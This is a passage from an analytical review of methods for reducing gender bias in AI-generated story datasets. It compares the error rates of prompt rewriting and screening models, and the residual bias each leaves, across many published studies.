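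The best threshold differs from one kind of text to another. It was 0.69 for these 134 sentences, but it was chosen after the fact, which inflates the 79.9%. It was 0.63 for 150 flagged sentences about age and zero for StereoSet. No threshold separates all the correct flags from the incorrect ones. A sentence about the Italian stereotype of a mother cooking pasta scored 0.72, and Görge and colleagues count it as a correct flag because they include sentences that merely mention a stereotype. "He's a muslim somali immigrant", a plain description, scored 0.723, so any threshold that removes the pasta sentence also removes this one.

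### Larger models and human readers

Other researchers have tested larger or newer models and defined bias differently. Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral*, had three models describe people in various professions. They counted a text as biased if it used "he" or "she" when nothing in the request called for it. Their test set had 1,000 such texts and 1,000 unbiased ones, including 300 about public figures like Nelson Mandela, for whom "he" is correct. GPT-4o-mini flagged 77% of the biased texts and 5.7% of the unbiased ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash flagged far fewer of both, at 44.2% and 0.6%.

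In *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (Sayeedi, Alam and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash made the opposite mistake and flagged many unbiased texts. It checked 1,439 translations for several kinds of bias, mostly cultural. Human reviewers found bias in 313 of them, and the model had flagged 299 of those, a recall of 95.5%. It had also flagged 552 of the 1,126 translations that the reviewers considered unbiased, a false-positive rate of 49%. Many translations were in the sample because the model had flagged them, so the false-positive rate would probably be lower on ordinary output.

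The next table applies these error rates to the 10,000 stories to show how much the two kinds of error matter. It isn't a ranking, because each rate comes from different material and a different definition.

| Screening model and test material | Recall | False-positive rate | Stories kept | Stereotyped share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, web sentences | 27% | 19% | 7,988 | 11.0% |
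| Gemini 1.5 Flash, texts about professions | 44% | 0.6% | 9,417 | 7.1% |
| Detection and scoring, web sentences | 60% | 14% | 8,011 | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, texts about professions | 77% | 5.7% | 8,574 | 3.2% |
| Detection step alone, web sentences | 87% | 37% | 5,745 | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, translations | 95.5% | 49% | 4,540 | 1.2% |

Even the strictest screen leaves about 54 stereotyped stories, and it discards more than half of the dataset to get there.

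People don't fully agree about bias, which limits how well any model can match them. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. In *Towards Fair Rankings*, Mousavian, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues (2025) asked models whether a text was biased towards men, biased towards women or neutral. GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.86 with the human labels on an existing test set built around gender stereotypes. On 893 real passages from a web search collection, it reached only 0.46, and the human raters agreed with one another at 0.575.

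The results depended heavily on the prompt. On the real passages, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a kappa of 0.22 with instructions alone, 0.57 with one solved example, and 0.28 with three. The definition of bias was also broad. Mousavian and colleagues count a passage about a nine-year-old boy who visits a clinic with his mother as biased towards males, and a screening model using that definition would reject ordinary stories about boys.

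Two models can also disagree about the same stories. Xu and Wang (2025), in *From Individuals to Interactions*, had six models write stories about a man and a woman, and had three other models judge which character had the higher social status. In GPT-4o's stories, two of the judges gave women the higher status more often, one by 13 percentage points and the other by 25. In a small Qwen model's stories, one of these two judges found a slight advantage for men and the other a slight advantage for women.

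Models do much better on narrower questions. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026), a study of stories and scripts, used GPT-4o-mini to record each main character's gender. When two people had named the same gender, the model's answer matched theirs 97% of the time.

Much stronger models are now available and would probably make fewer simple mistakes, such as treating a plain description as a stereotype, but they can't settle questions people disagree about.

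### Subtle and flattering stereotypes

Suppose Martin and Martina both miss the birthday party. Martin buys his daughter a bicycle, while Martina lies awake wondering whether she is a bad mother. No sentence in Martina's story states a belief about women. "Martina lay awake" describes one person on one night, so the natural answer to the six questions above is "no". The scoring form wouldn't help, because it covers general statements and lasting traits. The story passes because of the definition, so a more capable model that followed the same instructions would pass it too.

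The second model is also likely to miss stereotypes that are complimentary rather than hostile, such as "Being a mother, Martina had endless patience with difficult customers." In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, sentences with a blank to fill with one of several social groups. For sentences about race, the models refused 13.6% of the time when the description was negative and 3.4% when it was positive. For caste, the figures were 8.7% and 1.0%. When the models answered, they almost always chose the group that the stereotype predicts, whether the description was positive or negative.

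Kumar and colleagues' figures don't establish how many flattering stereotypes a gender screen would miss. They come from tests of what models write, and a model may detect a stereotype in someone else's text even if it would produce the same one itself. The figures also concern race and caste. They are still a reason to test a gender screen on flattering stereotypes, which a developer can do by adding some to the labelled examples.

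### Patterns across many stories

A screening model that checks the stories one at a time would miss the imbalance among the hundred engineers, or a portrayal gap, even if it judged every story correctly.

Texts that each seem ordinary can still show gender bias as a set. For *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, for 150 persuasive messages, each in one version for a man and one for a woman. Llama 3.3 called learning a language "a game-changer for our careers" in a message to a brother, and wrote of spending "quality time together" in the version for a sister. Across the set, every model's messages to women were warmer and more emotional, and those to men were more direct. Human readers compared only Llama 3.3's messages, and they confirmed the difference.

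The judge in that study was also a language model, GPT-4o, but it read both messages in a pair together and scored the difference from −3 to 3. It scored each pair once in each order, in case it favoured whichever message came first. A developer could use a screening model in the same way on matched stories. This would measure the gap, but it wouldn't identify anything to discard, because neither the message about careers nor the one about quality time is wrong.

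An imbalance in the number of male and female characters is just as hard to detect from a single story. Kazemi and colleagues asked eight models who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The answers broadly matched those of 695 people from the same countries. When the models wrote scripts and stories about the same roles, the characters were more often male than in the answers, by 0.72 points on a scale from −2 to 2. The shift was clear with prompts in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, and much smaller with English prompts about India, Kenya and Nigeria.

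A model can give sensible answers about gender roles and still write stories that are unbalanced as a set. Asking it to approve the stories one by one wouldn't reveal the imbalance. The developer can instead have it record each main character's gender, then count the answers. Models are evidently good at recording gender, which is a narrower task.

### Errors that the generator and the screen share

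The screening model itself selected the 360 stereotyped stories that passed in the worked example, so they are not a random sample. How much a second screening model would help depends on how many of those same stories it would also pass.

Suppose the second model also has a recall of 70%. If its errors are independent of the first model's, it catches 252 of the 360 that the first missed and leaves 108, but it catches none if it misses exactly the same cases. If the errors partly overlap, it might catch only 72 and leave 288. Its recall on the original 1,200 could still be 70%, because it would mostly catch the same obvious cases as the first model. The developer can't tell from recall alone how much the two models' errors overlap.

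The generator and the screening model can also share a bias. A generator that has learned from web pages that flight attendants are women will write "she", and a screening model that has learned from similar pages may not flag it. Liu and colleagues found that screening models accepted some texts because of the same associations that had probably produced them. Gemini 1.5 Flash passed texts that were biased by the study's definition, and wrote in its explanations that calling a flight attendant "she" was reasonable because language mirrors reality. GPT-4o-mini passed some texts because it treated "he" as the normal pronoun for a professional.

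These examples show that shared errors occur, but not how common they are. Liu and colleagues didn't compare the overlap with what chance would produce, and they tested small models from 2024. A screening model from another company also isn't always the better choice. In a test that covered unsafe translations and partisan answers but not gender bias, they had GPT-4o-mini check the other models' output. It was more accurate than those models had been when checking their own output, but less accurate than when it checked its own. A weak model whose blind spots differ from the generator's may therefore be a worse screen than a strong model that shares some of them.

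Two models can agree and still both be wrong. When Pauli and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a Qwen model as judge, the differences between messages to women and to men fell in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.85. Both judges may have detected a real difference, or they may have learned the same idea of what sounds feminine. The human readers made the first explanation more likely. A screen can be checked in a similar way by having people read a random sample of the stories that passed.

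### When mistaken flags fall on one gender

A screen can also undo the balance that prompt rewriting achieved. Suppose that half of the 10,000 stories are about women and half are about men, with 600 stereotyped stories in each half. Suppose also that the false-positive rate is still 10% on average, but is 15% for stories about women and 5% for stories about men.

| | Stereotyped stories kept | Other stories kept | All stories kept |
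|---|---|---|---|
| About women | 180 | 3,740 | 3,920 |
| About men | 180 | 4,180 | 4,360 |

The total is still 8,280, so the overall figures don't show the problem, but women now appear in 47.3% of the stories instead of half. Equal error rates wouldn't guarantee balance either. If 800 of the stories about women and 400 of those about men contained stereotypes, a screen with the same recall and false-positive rate for both would keep 4,020 stories about women and 4,260 about men, because it would remove more stereotyped stories about women.

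Screening models seem to treat the genders differently, though the evidence is indirect. In one test by Mousavian and colleagues, the open model Mixtral correctly classified 63% of texts with stereotypes about women and 76% of those with stereotypes about men. GPT-4o did slightly better on those about women, with 92% against 87%. These figures don't measure false positives, and with only 120 texts about women and 54 about men, the differences could be due to chance. They are still reason enough to measure false-positive and false-negative rates separately for stories about women and stories about men.

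Regenerating each discarded story from its own prompt until both halves are full again restores the number of stories, but not the content that the screen removed. If the screen tends to reject stories in which a woman looks after a child or faces prejudice at work, the replacements that pass will be those in which neither happens. The dataset will then have 5,000 stories about women that leave out experiences many women have.

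## How much bias remains after rewriting and screening?

In published results, the remaining bias ranges from almost none of the original to more than the original, and few of these results come from applying rewriting and screening together to generated text. The clearest figures are for the imbalance between female and male words. In the largest test, careful swapping left 37% of that imbalance.

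### The imbalance between female and male words

Görge and colleagues ran that test on the Small Heap, the corpus of human-written web text. They first removed 13,452 sentences with strong stereotypes, 2.6% of the sentences that contained a gendered word. They then made two versions of the rest, swapping words with plain CDA in one and with the pipeline that checks each swap in the other. The table also includes Bartl and Leavy's neutralised version of the corpus, which went through neither step. The scores are as published, and the female shares are calculated from the scores and the word counts.

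| Version of the corpus | DR score | Share of the original score left | Female share of gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.216 | 100% | 28% |
| Neutral nouns and "they" | 0.145 | 67% | 36% |
| Plain swapping | 0.121 | 56% | 62% |
| Careful swapping | 0.080 | 37% | 42% |

Plain swapping replaced the shortage of women with an excess, rather than leaving 56% of the shortage in place. The program changed 189,667 sentences, always from male words to female ones. Even if it changed only one word in each, about 425,000 of the corpus's 828,000 terms would be female, which is already a slight majority. The score of 0.121 must therefore mean that about 62% of the terms were female, not 38%. As expected, swapping half of all the male sentences overshot an even split.

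The careful pipeline changed only 80,279 sentences and almost certainly left the female share below half. Its score is consistent with either a female share of 42% or a female majority. A share of 42% would require about 1.4 changed words per sentence, which is realistic. A female majority would require about three, but sentences with any gendered words contained only 1.6 of them on average.

The 67% for the neutralised corpus probably understates how much changed, because the DR score doesn't depend on the total number of gendered words. If a corpus goes from 700 male and 300 female words to 70 and 30, the score stays at 0.2 even though 90% of the gendered words are gone.

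A low score can also come from bad edits. For age, plain swapping left 15% of the imbalance, but it made the right decision in only 23% of the sentences a person checked. Careful swapping was right in 78% but left 94% of the imbalance.

None of these scores covers stereotypes. The 13,452 deleted sentences show how much the filter removed, but the number that it missed is unknown.

### Prompts that ask for balance

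A developer who generates text can ask for equal numbers in the prompt, but this can overshoot too. Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, had three models, all since superseded, write 24 short stories about people in each of 25 occupational groups. The first prompt asked only that the characters have a gender and an ethnicity. The second asked for equal and balanced proportions. The third also included the model's own explanation of why its first stories were uneven. The study had no screening step. The table shows how many of the 25 groups had exactly 12 women and 12 men.

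| Model | First prompt | Request for balance | Request with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 16 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 21 | 17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 10 | 11 | 8 |

The explanation helped Claude, but Llama did better without it. GPT-4 Turbo ended up less balanced than it started. With the third prompt, women outnumbered men in 17 groups and men outnumbered women in none.

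The share of bias left depends on how it is measured, even within the same set of stories. Claude's uneven groups fell from 14 to 4, which leaves 29%. The share of its stories about women fell from 51.5% to 50.2%, so the overall imbalance fell from 1.5 percentage points to 0.2, which leaves 13%. For GPT-4 Turbo, the number of uneven groups rose by 13%, while the overall imbalance started at only nine stories out of 600 and grew to about two and a half times that size.

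Each model wrote all 24 stories in one answer, so it could take account of the characters it had already written. If each character's gender were an independent coin toss, only about four of the 25 groups would split exactly evenly. With the first prompt, all three models split more groups evenly than that. A generator usually writes one story per prompt and can't see the others, so asking it for balance may work less well.

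### Rewriting and filtering over three generations

*Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of prompt rewriting and model screening, although it never combines them. The researchers used Gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, and fed its output back to it as new prompts. Each run began with 50 instructions, such as "Describe the responsibilities of a nurse". The model wrote five new instructions from each one and repeated this with every new set, so the third generation had 6,250. The researchers aimed for a starting bias of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.6 by varying the mix of 12 occupations associated with women, 12 associated with men and 20 neutral prompts.

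They ran the process in four ways. The first did nothing to reduce bias. The second paired each gendered prompt with its opposite, for example by adding prompts about male nurses and female engineers. The third used a fixed rule, not a second model, to score instructions for stereotyped wording and discarded any that scored above 0.4. The fourth added neutral instructions until the dataset was as large as the one with swapped prompts, to check whether size alone made a difference.

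To compare the results, Kattamuri and colleagues turned each instruction into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They trained a simple classifier to predict from the embedding whether the instruction was associated with women or men. The bias score is the absolute difference between the two predicted probabilities. They call this a downstream score because it comes from a trained model, but this model only classifies instructions and doesn't write text.

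| Strategy | Starting level 0.1 | Starting level 0.3 | Starting level 0.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.424 | 0.140 | 0.057 | 0.207 |
| Gender-swapped prompts | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.039 | 0.018 |
| Filtering | 0.241 | 0.278 | 0.057 | 0.192 |
| Neutral prompts added | 0.424 | 0.124 | 0.108 | 0.219 |

Gender-swapped prompts left 1.2%, 6.4% and 68.4% of the bias score at the three starting levels. Filtering left 57% of the score at the lowest level, doubled it at the middle level and did not change it at the highest, so the average fell by only about 7%. Kattamuri and colleagues suggest that the filter also removed useful instructions and made the dataset less varied.

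The headline result is that swapping reduced bias by 91%. This figure compares the averages in the last column, and it depends largely on the lowest starting level, which accounts for 68% of the untreated total. The mean of the three separate reductions is about 75%. Both figures are much higher than the reduction at the highest starting level, where swapping removed less than a third of the score.

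Even the one-third improvement from swapping may be noise. Adding neutral prompts was supposed to be a harmless control, but at the same level it nearly doubled the score, from 0.057 to 0.108. That change is almost three times as large as the improvement. The researchers ran significance tests on another measure but not on this one.

The scores for the untreated datasets are also in the wrong order. A measure of bias should rise with the amount of bias the researchers put in, but the dataset that started with the least bias scored 0.424 and the one that started with the most scored 0.057.

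One possible explanation is that the score mainly reflects whether the instructions as a whole lean towards one gender. A starting set with only a few gendered prompts could easily lean one way. Adding a gender-swapped version of each one would bring the score close to zero by design, whatever the instructions said about women and men. If so, the reductions of more than 90% are good evidence that swapping evens out the number of prompts about each gender, but weak evidence about stereotypes.

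### Whether the bias drifts back

Kattamuri and colleagues also tracked whether untreated datasets keep the level of bias they start with, using two other measures. The rule-based score is the share of gendered instructions that pair a pronoun with a stereotypical occupation. The embedding score is the share of instructions that are clearly closer in meaning to one gender's starting prompts than to the other's. An instruction about nursing can count as biased on the embedding score without mentioning a woman, because the female-associated prompts include nurses.

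| Target starting level | Embedding score, start to third generation | Rule-based score, start to third generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.080 to 0.109 (+36%) | 0.200 to 0.342 (+71%) |
| 0.3 | 0.180 to 0.134 (−26%) | 0.467 to 0.579 (+24%) |
| 0.6 | 0.273 to 0.203 (−26%) | 0.542 to 0.535 (−1%) |

Kattamuri and colleagues conclude from the embedding scores that the model has an equilibrium: its output returns to a bias level between about 0.11 and 0.13 wherever it starts. If they are right, a developer who balanced only the first prompts and then let the model write its own would see the bias grow back. To prevent this, the developer would have to rewrite the prompts in every generation.

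The data support a weaker claim, that the three embedding scores moved closer together. The gap between the highest and the lowest halved. But the run with the most initial bias ended at 0.203, far above the supposed equilibrium. Its score was still falling, and three generations are too few to tell where it would have stopped. The 36% rise from the lowest level is also weaker evidence than it appears. The starting score of 0.080 means that four of the 50 starting instructions counted as biased. With six, it would have been 0.120, higher than the final 0.109.

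Whether bias grew also depends on which measure is used. At the middle level, the embedding score fell by about a quarter, while the rule-based score rose by about a quarter.

The scores conflict in a similar way for the swapped prompts, which had the lowest downstream scores but the highest embedding scores. Kattamuri and colleagues call this a paradox. They explain that swapping produces two distinct groups of instructions, one for each gender, and that the embedding score reflects the distance between the groups even when they are equally large. This explanation is plausible but may be unnecessary, because the difference in embedding scores between swapped and untreated prompts could easily be due to chance (p = 0.80).

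Training a model on its own text changes the model, unlike giving it that text as prompts. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written professional biographies, then for five rounds on biographies it had generated. They didn't try to remove any bias. After each round, they had the model choose the right profession for real biographies from two options, and compared its accuracy for women and men.

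The gap between women and men grew from 13.18 to 19.38 when the model generated each biography by continuing the first 30 tokens of a real one. When the prompt instead contained three example biographies, the gap peaked at 18.82 in the second round and fell to 13.45 by the fifth.

The second result may not be a return to equilibrium, because the model had deteriorated overall. Its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question, had dropped from 42% to 25%, the score expected from guessing. A model that does worse for everyone can easily have a smaller gap. When each round of training started afresh instead of from the previous round's model, the gap after five rounds was about 18 or 19 with either kind of prompt.

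Proskurina and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may behave differently. Still, their results are a reason not to assume that bias left in a dataset will fade if a model trained on it writes the next dataset.

### Datasets that went through both steps

Few dataset papers or dataset cards (the descriptions developers publish with their data) seem to report how much gender bias remained after both rewriting and screening. Görge and colleagues applied versions of both steps, but to human-written text, and they reported before-and-after figures only for the balance of gendered words.

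Karri and colleagues come closest to measuring the bias that remains in generated text. They had GPT-4 rewrite their sentences for the other gender, then discarded any results that toxicity and stereotype detectors flagged. But their figure for the remaining bias describes a classifier, not the dataset. The classifier decided whether a sentence mentioned cash, and the bias gap is the difference between its accuracy on sentences about women and on sentences about men.

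| Training data | Overall accuracy | Bias gap, in percentage points | Share of the gap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 96.7% | 7.2 | 100% |
| With plain swaps added | 95.6% | 0.7 | 10% |
| With screened GPT-4 rewrites added | 99.1% | 1.9 | 26% |

Swapping without screening left a smaller gap than the full method, though the full method gave the best accuracy. We can't learn much about stereotypes from either result. If every woman in the sentences paid cash for lipstick and every man paid cash for power tools, the classifier could still find the word "cash" equally well for both, leaving no gap.

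Parihar and colleagues' filter targets confusing sentences rather than biased ones. They judge their method by how models behave after training on the text, so they don't measure the bias in the text itself.

One dataset written by a language model has a direct figure for gender bias, although it went through neither prompt rewriting nor model screening. In *GenderAlign*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) built about 8,000 short dialogues for teaching models to prefer unbiased answers. Each dialogue has a question about gender, a preferred reply and a worse one. GPT-3.5 wrote the questions and the preferred replies, with instructions to stay neutral. Three people assessed the replies, and 99.7% of the preferred ones were free of gender bias. If that rate holds for the whole dataset, about 24 of the preferred replies are biased.

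The figure is useful because it describes the text a model will learn from. Zhang and colleagues also checked HH-RLHF, an older and widely used dataset of the same type, and found gender bias in 293 (9.3%) of the 3,154 preferred replies that were meant to reduce it. That comparison could help a developer choose between the two datasets.

We can't calculate from the 0.3% what share of the original bias remains, because there is no earlier version of the same replies to compare. The worse replies, 50.4% of which were biased, can't serve as a baseline because they came from a different model that had not been trained to avoid such answers. The reviewers also judged replies one at a time, so the 0.3% doesn't cover patterns across the dataset.

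### Why an average would be meaningless

These percentages are shares of different things, so they can't be meaningfully averaged. Careful swapping left 37% of the imbalance between female and male words in the Small Heap, which reflects how often women appear. In the worked example with 10,000 stories, screening cut the share of stories that make stereotyped claims about women from 12% to 4.3%, which is 36% of the original share. The two results are close by coincidence.

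Multiplying the two figures to get a residual of 13% would be just as wrong, because it assumes that both steps reduce the same quantity. Rewriting mostly changes how many women and men appear in the texts, while screening removes individual texts and can even disturb the balance that rewriting achieved.

A percentage reduction also doesn't show how imbalanced a dataset was to begin with. If one dataset's DR score falls from 0.40 to 0.20 and another's falls from 0.02 to 0.015, the first has the larger reduction (50% against 25%), but the second is far more balanced.

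Görge and colleagues had to leave many sentences about real people and events unchanged. That limit doesn't apply to stories about invented people, so the 37% is probably too pessimistic a forecast of representation bias in a dataset of such stories. There is no comparable figure for stereotypes or portrayal gaps, because none of these studies counted them in generated text both before and after rewriting and screening.

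## Why does some of the bias survive?

Prompt rewriting changes how many stories are about women, and screening removes stories that a second model flags as stereotyped. Neither step changes the generator, which can still write different kinds of stories about Martina and Martin. Better prompts would reduce some of the remaining bias, but a better screening model would help much less, because most of this bias is in stories that are fine individually.

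### Different stories for women and men

*Beyond Surface Cues* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes two generated stories about children who play at being lawyers. Lila turns her treehouse into a courtroom and investigates her little brother for stealing cookies. Leo holds a mock trial in front of his classmates at his school's career day. Neither story gives a good reason to screen it out, but Lila plays at home while Leo performs in public. If a generator often repeated this pattern, a dataset with as many girls as boys would still suggest that public life is for boys.

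Matched prompts can show whether a generator does this often, which one pair of stories can't. The largest such test is the comparison of bedtime stories for daughters and sons. Besides the differences in agency and communion, Muthukumarana and colleagues found that words for ability were 13.0% more frequent in stories for sons, and words for sociability were 14.4% less frequent. Words for morality hardly differed. In all 15 models with enough stories to compare, the balance between agency and communion tilted towards agency for sons, although the tilt in Mistral 7B could be due to chance.

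The models reached this tilt in different ways. GPT-4.1 used almost as many agency words for daughters as for sons, but fewer communion words for sons. Gemma 3 12B used about 10% more agency words for sons than for daughters, and used communion words almost equally for both. A developer who told GPT-4.1 to make its stories for daughters more assertive would therefore be correcting a difference that barely exists in that model.

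The same kind of gap appears in persuasive messages. Pauli and colleagues also asked for political arguments aimed at a female or a male audience. Llama 3.3's case against a carbon tax cited grocery prices and the burden on single mothers when aimed at women, and job losses in male-dominated industries when aimed at men. Across all its arguments, "child" appeared 31 times in the versions for women and 4 times in those for men, while "innovation" appeared 2 and 27 times, respectively.

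The direction of these differences is more certain than their size. Only 6% of Llama 3.3's message pairs showed no difference in any of the 19 categories of persuasive language, but the judge had instructions to avoid a score of zero where possible, so it probably scored some trivial differences as small ones. Newer models didn't always do better. GPT-5's messages, for example, had a larger overall gap than GPT-4.1's.

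Stereotypes also work in the other direction, from traits to gender. Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, had five models write 148,082 short children's stories from prompts that didn't specify anyone's gender. Some prompts asked only for a simple story. Others added one, two or six items from a list of 28: 12 traits that psychologists have linked to stereotypes of men (such as assertiveness), 12 linked to stereotypes of women (such as empathy) and four neutral items. The researchers then counted names and other gendered words from a list of 14,255. The shares in the table are calculated from the gaps they published.

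| Model | Male share of gendered words, no trait requested | Increase in the male share when the trait is stereotypically male rather than female |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | 47% | 2 percentage points |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 71% | 10 points |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70B version | 69% | 18 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73% | 9 points |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 15 points |

The last column compares stories with one requested trait. It shows only the difference between the two kinds of trait because the published changes for each kind are inconsistent with the published average for all one-trait stories. When a prompt combined a stereotypically male trait with a stereotypically female one, their effects largely cancelled out. The larger models followed the stereotypes more closely, though the smallest model wrote the weakest stories and often failed to express the trait.

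These figures show what happens when a developer varies the characters' traits and leaves their gender open. They don't show how the models describe women and men, because the prompts never set a gender. If a developer generates 500 stories about an empathetic character and 500 about an assertive one, the empathetic set will probably have more women. Prompt rewriting can fix this if the developer asks for empathetic men as often as empathetic women.

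The generators probably learned such habits from human fiction. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz, 2024) compared 206,226 stories by GPT-3.5, now long superseded, with 272,600 that Reddit users had written from the same prompts. Both sets used more words about appearance and fewer about intellect for female protagonists than for male ones. The prompts didn't fix the protagonist's gender, so some of the difference may come from women and men appearing in different plots.

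Muthukumarana and colleagues tried without success to remove the difference from inside a small model, Llama-3.2-3B. They could tell from the model's internal activity whether a prompt mentioned a daughter or a son. But when they swapped this activity between matched prompts, the effect on agency and communion words was not reliably different from that of a random disturbance of the same size. They intervened only at the last token of the prompt, so a change elsewhere might still work.

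Adding more prompts with the gender swapped won't close a portrayal gap, because the gap appears even when the prompts differ only in gender. More detailed prompts should help, because they leave the generator less to invent. If the prompt states that the salesperson misses the party, lies to the boss and drives home through the night, both Martin and Martina do so. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) goes further by giving Martina the same plot as Martin. A better screening model would do little here, because there is nothing for it to discard.

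Telling a model in general terms to avoid bias is less dependable than giving it details. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested four open models on sentences with two occupations and one pronoun. They measured how much more often each model linked each occupation to "he" than to "she", first from the model's raw word probabilities and then with ordinary prompts. The two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model. None of the debiasing prompts they tried reduced bias consistently across models, tasks and social groups.

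Despite that correlation, a plain prompt cut the average bias in Llama 3 70B from 22.0% to 9.9%. But the occupations still leaned toward the same gender as before. Deciding who a pronoun refers to is a much narrower task than writing a story, so these results are only a rough guide to what a debiasing prompt would do for Martina.

### Clues in the rest of the text

A developer trying to remove gender from the text altogether can easily take out names, pronouns and words like "saleswoman", but the rest of the text may still reveal the character's gender.

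Researchers knew that gender bias can survive the removal of explicit gender cues before language models wrote much training text. In *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga and colleagues removed names and pronouns from online biographies and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation. The classifiers were still more accurate for women in some occupations and for men in others. The same year, Gonen and Goldberg's *Lipstick on a Pig* examined word embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to remove gender. "Nurse" was no longer especially close to explicitly female words, but it was still close to words like "receptionist", so the original grouping of words by gender stereotype was easy to recover.

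Feng and colleagues repeated this kind of test on stories and news items that 12 current language models wrote about people in 18 occupations, in English, French and Chinese. They trained a simple classifier on embeddings of the texts to predict whether the protagonist was female or male. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen text about a woman a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen text about a man. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier gets 1.

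With the full texts, the AUC was at least 0.992 in every language, as expected when the text contains words like "she". The researchers then deleted the protagonists' names and a list of gendered terms from a smaller sample with equal numbers of women and men. The AUC fell by 0.230 to 0.365 in English and by 0.320 to 0.342 in Chinese. If the AUC for this sample also started close to 1, it was still roughly 0.63 to 0.77 in English after the deletions, which is clearly better than guessing.

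In French, the AUC fell by no more than 0.037, probably because French grammar marks gender in word endings. "Camille est arrivée fatiguée" (Camille arrived tired) is about a woman and "Camille est arrivé fatigué" is about a man, although neither sentence has a pronoun and Camille can be a man's or a woman's name. Deleting the words on a list doesn't remove these endings.

Some of the bias that remained in English may reflect which jobs the stories gave to women and men. If most nurses were women, a classifier could guess a character's gender from a hospital setting. The test didn't prevent this, because a classifier could be trained on one model's stories about nurses and then tested on another model's. Prompt rewriting would remove this clue by making half of the nurses men, but it wouldn't remove clues from differences in how the stories describe female and male nurses.

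Letters of recommendation written by people contain the second sort of clue. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) used real letters for applicants to a medical residency programme, so the field was the same for everyone. After the researchers changed every name and pronoun to a female one, models still identified the applicant's gender with 63% accuracy. The researchers then masked the adjectives, verbs and nouns that revealed the most about gender, and accuracy fell only to 60%.

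These letters are weak evidence of a large difference between the genders. Accuracy can look high when one gender is more common, and the models scored only 57% on macro F1, which gives both genders equal weight. But the small drop after masking suggests that many words each give a slight clue to gender, so a longer list of forbidden words would not remove every clue.

Pauli and colleagues ran a similar test on generated text, replacing all the gendered terms in Llama 3.3's answers with neutral ones and having the judge score each pair again. Before the replacement, 98% of the political arguments for women and 73% of those for men contained such a term. Yet the 19 categories of persuasive language came out in almost the same order as before, with a rank correlation of 0.987. An equal drop in every category would not change the rank correlation, so the differences may have shrunk, but their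 pattern clearly survived.

Any method that looks for gendered pronouns can miss gender in first-person stories. "I loosened my tie and drove home" suggests a man without using one. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) reports that, of 9,600 narratives generated from prompts that specified a gender, 15.9% were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns. A program that swaps pronouns would leave those texts unchanged.

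Gender clues aren't always harmful. A reader who learns from a French adjective that Camille is a woman learns nothing false or demeaning about women. The clues matter for bias when they are traits and activities, such as warmth in one set of letters and leadership in the other. Deleting more clues is a poor remedy for this, and a screening model that rejected every text with a clue would reject nearly all the French ones. It is better to control what happens in the story, so that the same activities occur with both genders.

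### Bias that depends on the task

A developer may choose a generator because it did well on a bias test, but a model that avoids stereotypes in one task may produce them in another. The training that makes a model cautious seems to work better on requests that look like a test of prejudice than on ordinary ones, such as a request for a bedtime story.

Kumar and colleagues argue for this explanation. They gave seven models seven tasks, including completing sentences and choosing which of two people should lead a team. Their stereotype score is the share of answers, excluding refusals, that match the stereotype, so 0.5 means no preference. The main results combine nine kinds of bias, including caste and political party. The average score for gender alone was 0.654.

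Claude Haiku 4.5 fits the explanation best. When it was asked which of two sentences about different groups was more plausible, it scored 0.156, meaning it usually chose against the stereotype. But not all the results fit the abstract's general claim that models counter stereotypes on openly sensitive tasks and reproduce them on subtler ones. On the leadership task, the models' answers averaged 0.98.

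GPT-5.4-mini refused 22.9% of the open leadership questions, and every answer it did give was stereotypical. When completing sentences, it refused only 1.6% of the prompts and scored 0.574. Even counting the prompts it refused, it gave stereotypical answers to up to 77% of the leadership questions, compared with about 56% of the sentence-completion prompts.

Refusals don't keep bias out of a dataset, because developers normally filter them out as broken output. Only the answers remain, and in this example all of them would be stereotypical.

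The results from Feng and colleagues concern only gender and show how much the task can matter. One of their measures is the stereotypical gender's average lead across the 18 occupations. In English, this lead was 50 to 80 percentage points when a model had to pick a gendered word for a job, 10 to 40 points in stories and close to zero in news items.

The news items weren't balanced, though. Women outnumbered men in them by more than 60 percentage points. A score close to zero is exactly what one would expect if women dominated every occupation, because the measure counts a female nurse as stereotypical and a female engineer as the opposite. Suppose that women were 80% of the protagonists in each of the eight occupations associated with women and the ten associated with men. The score would be

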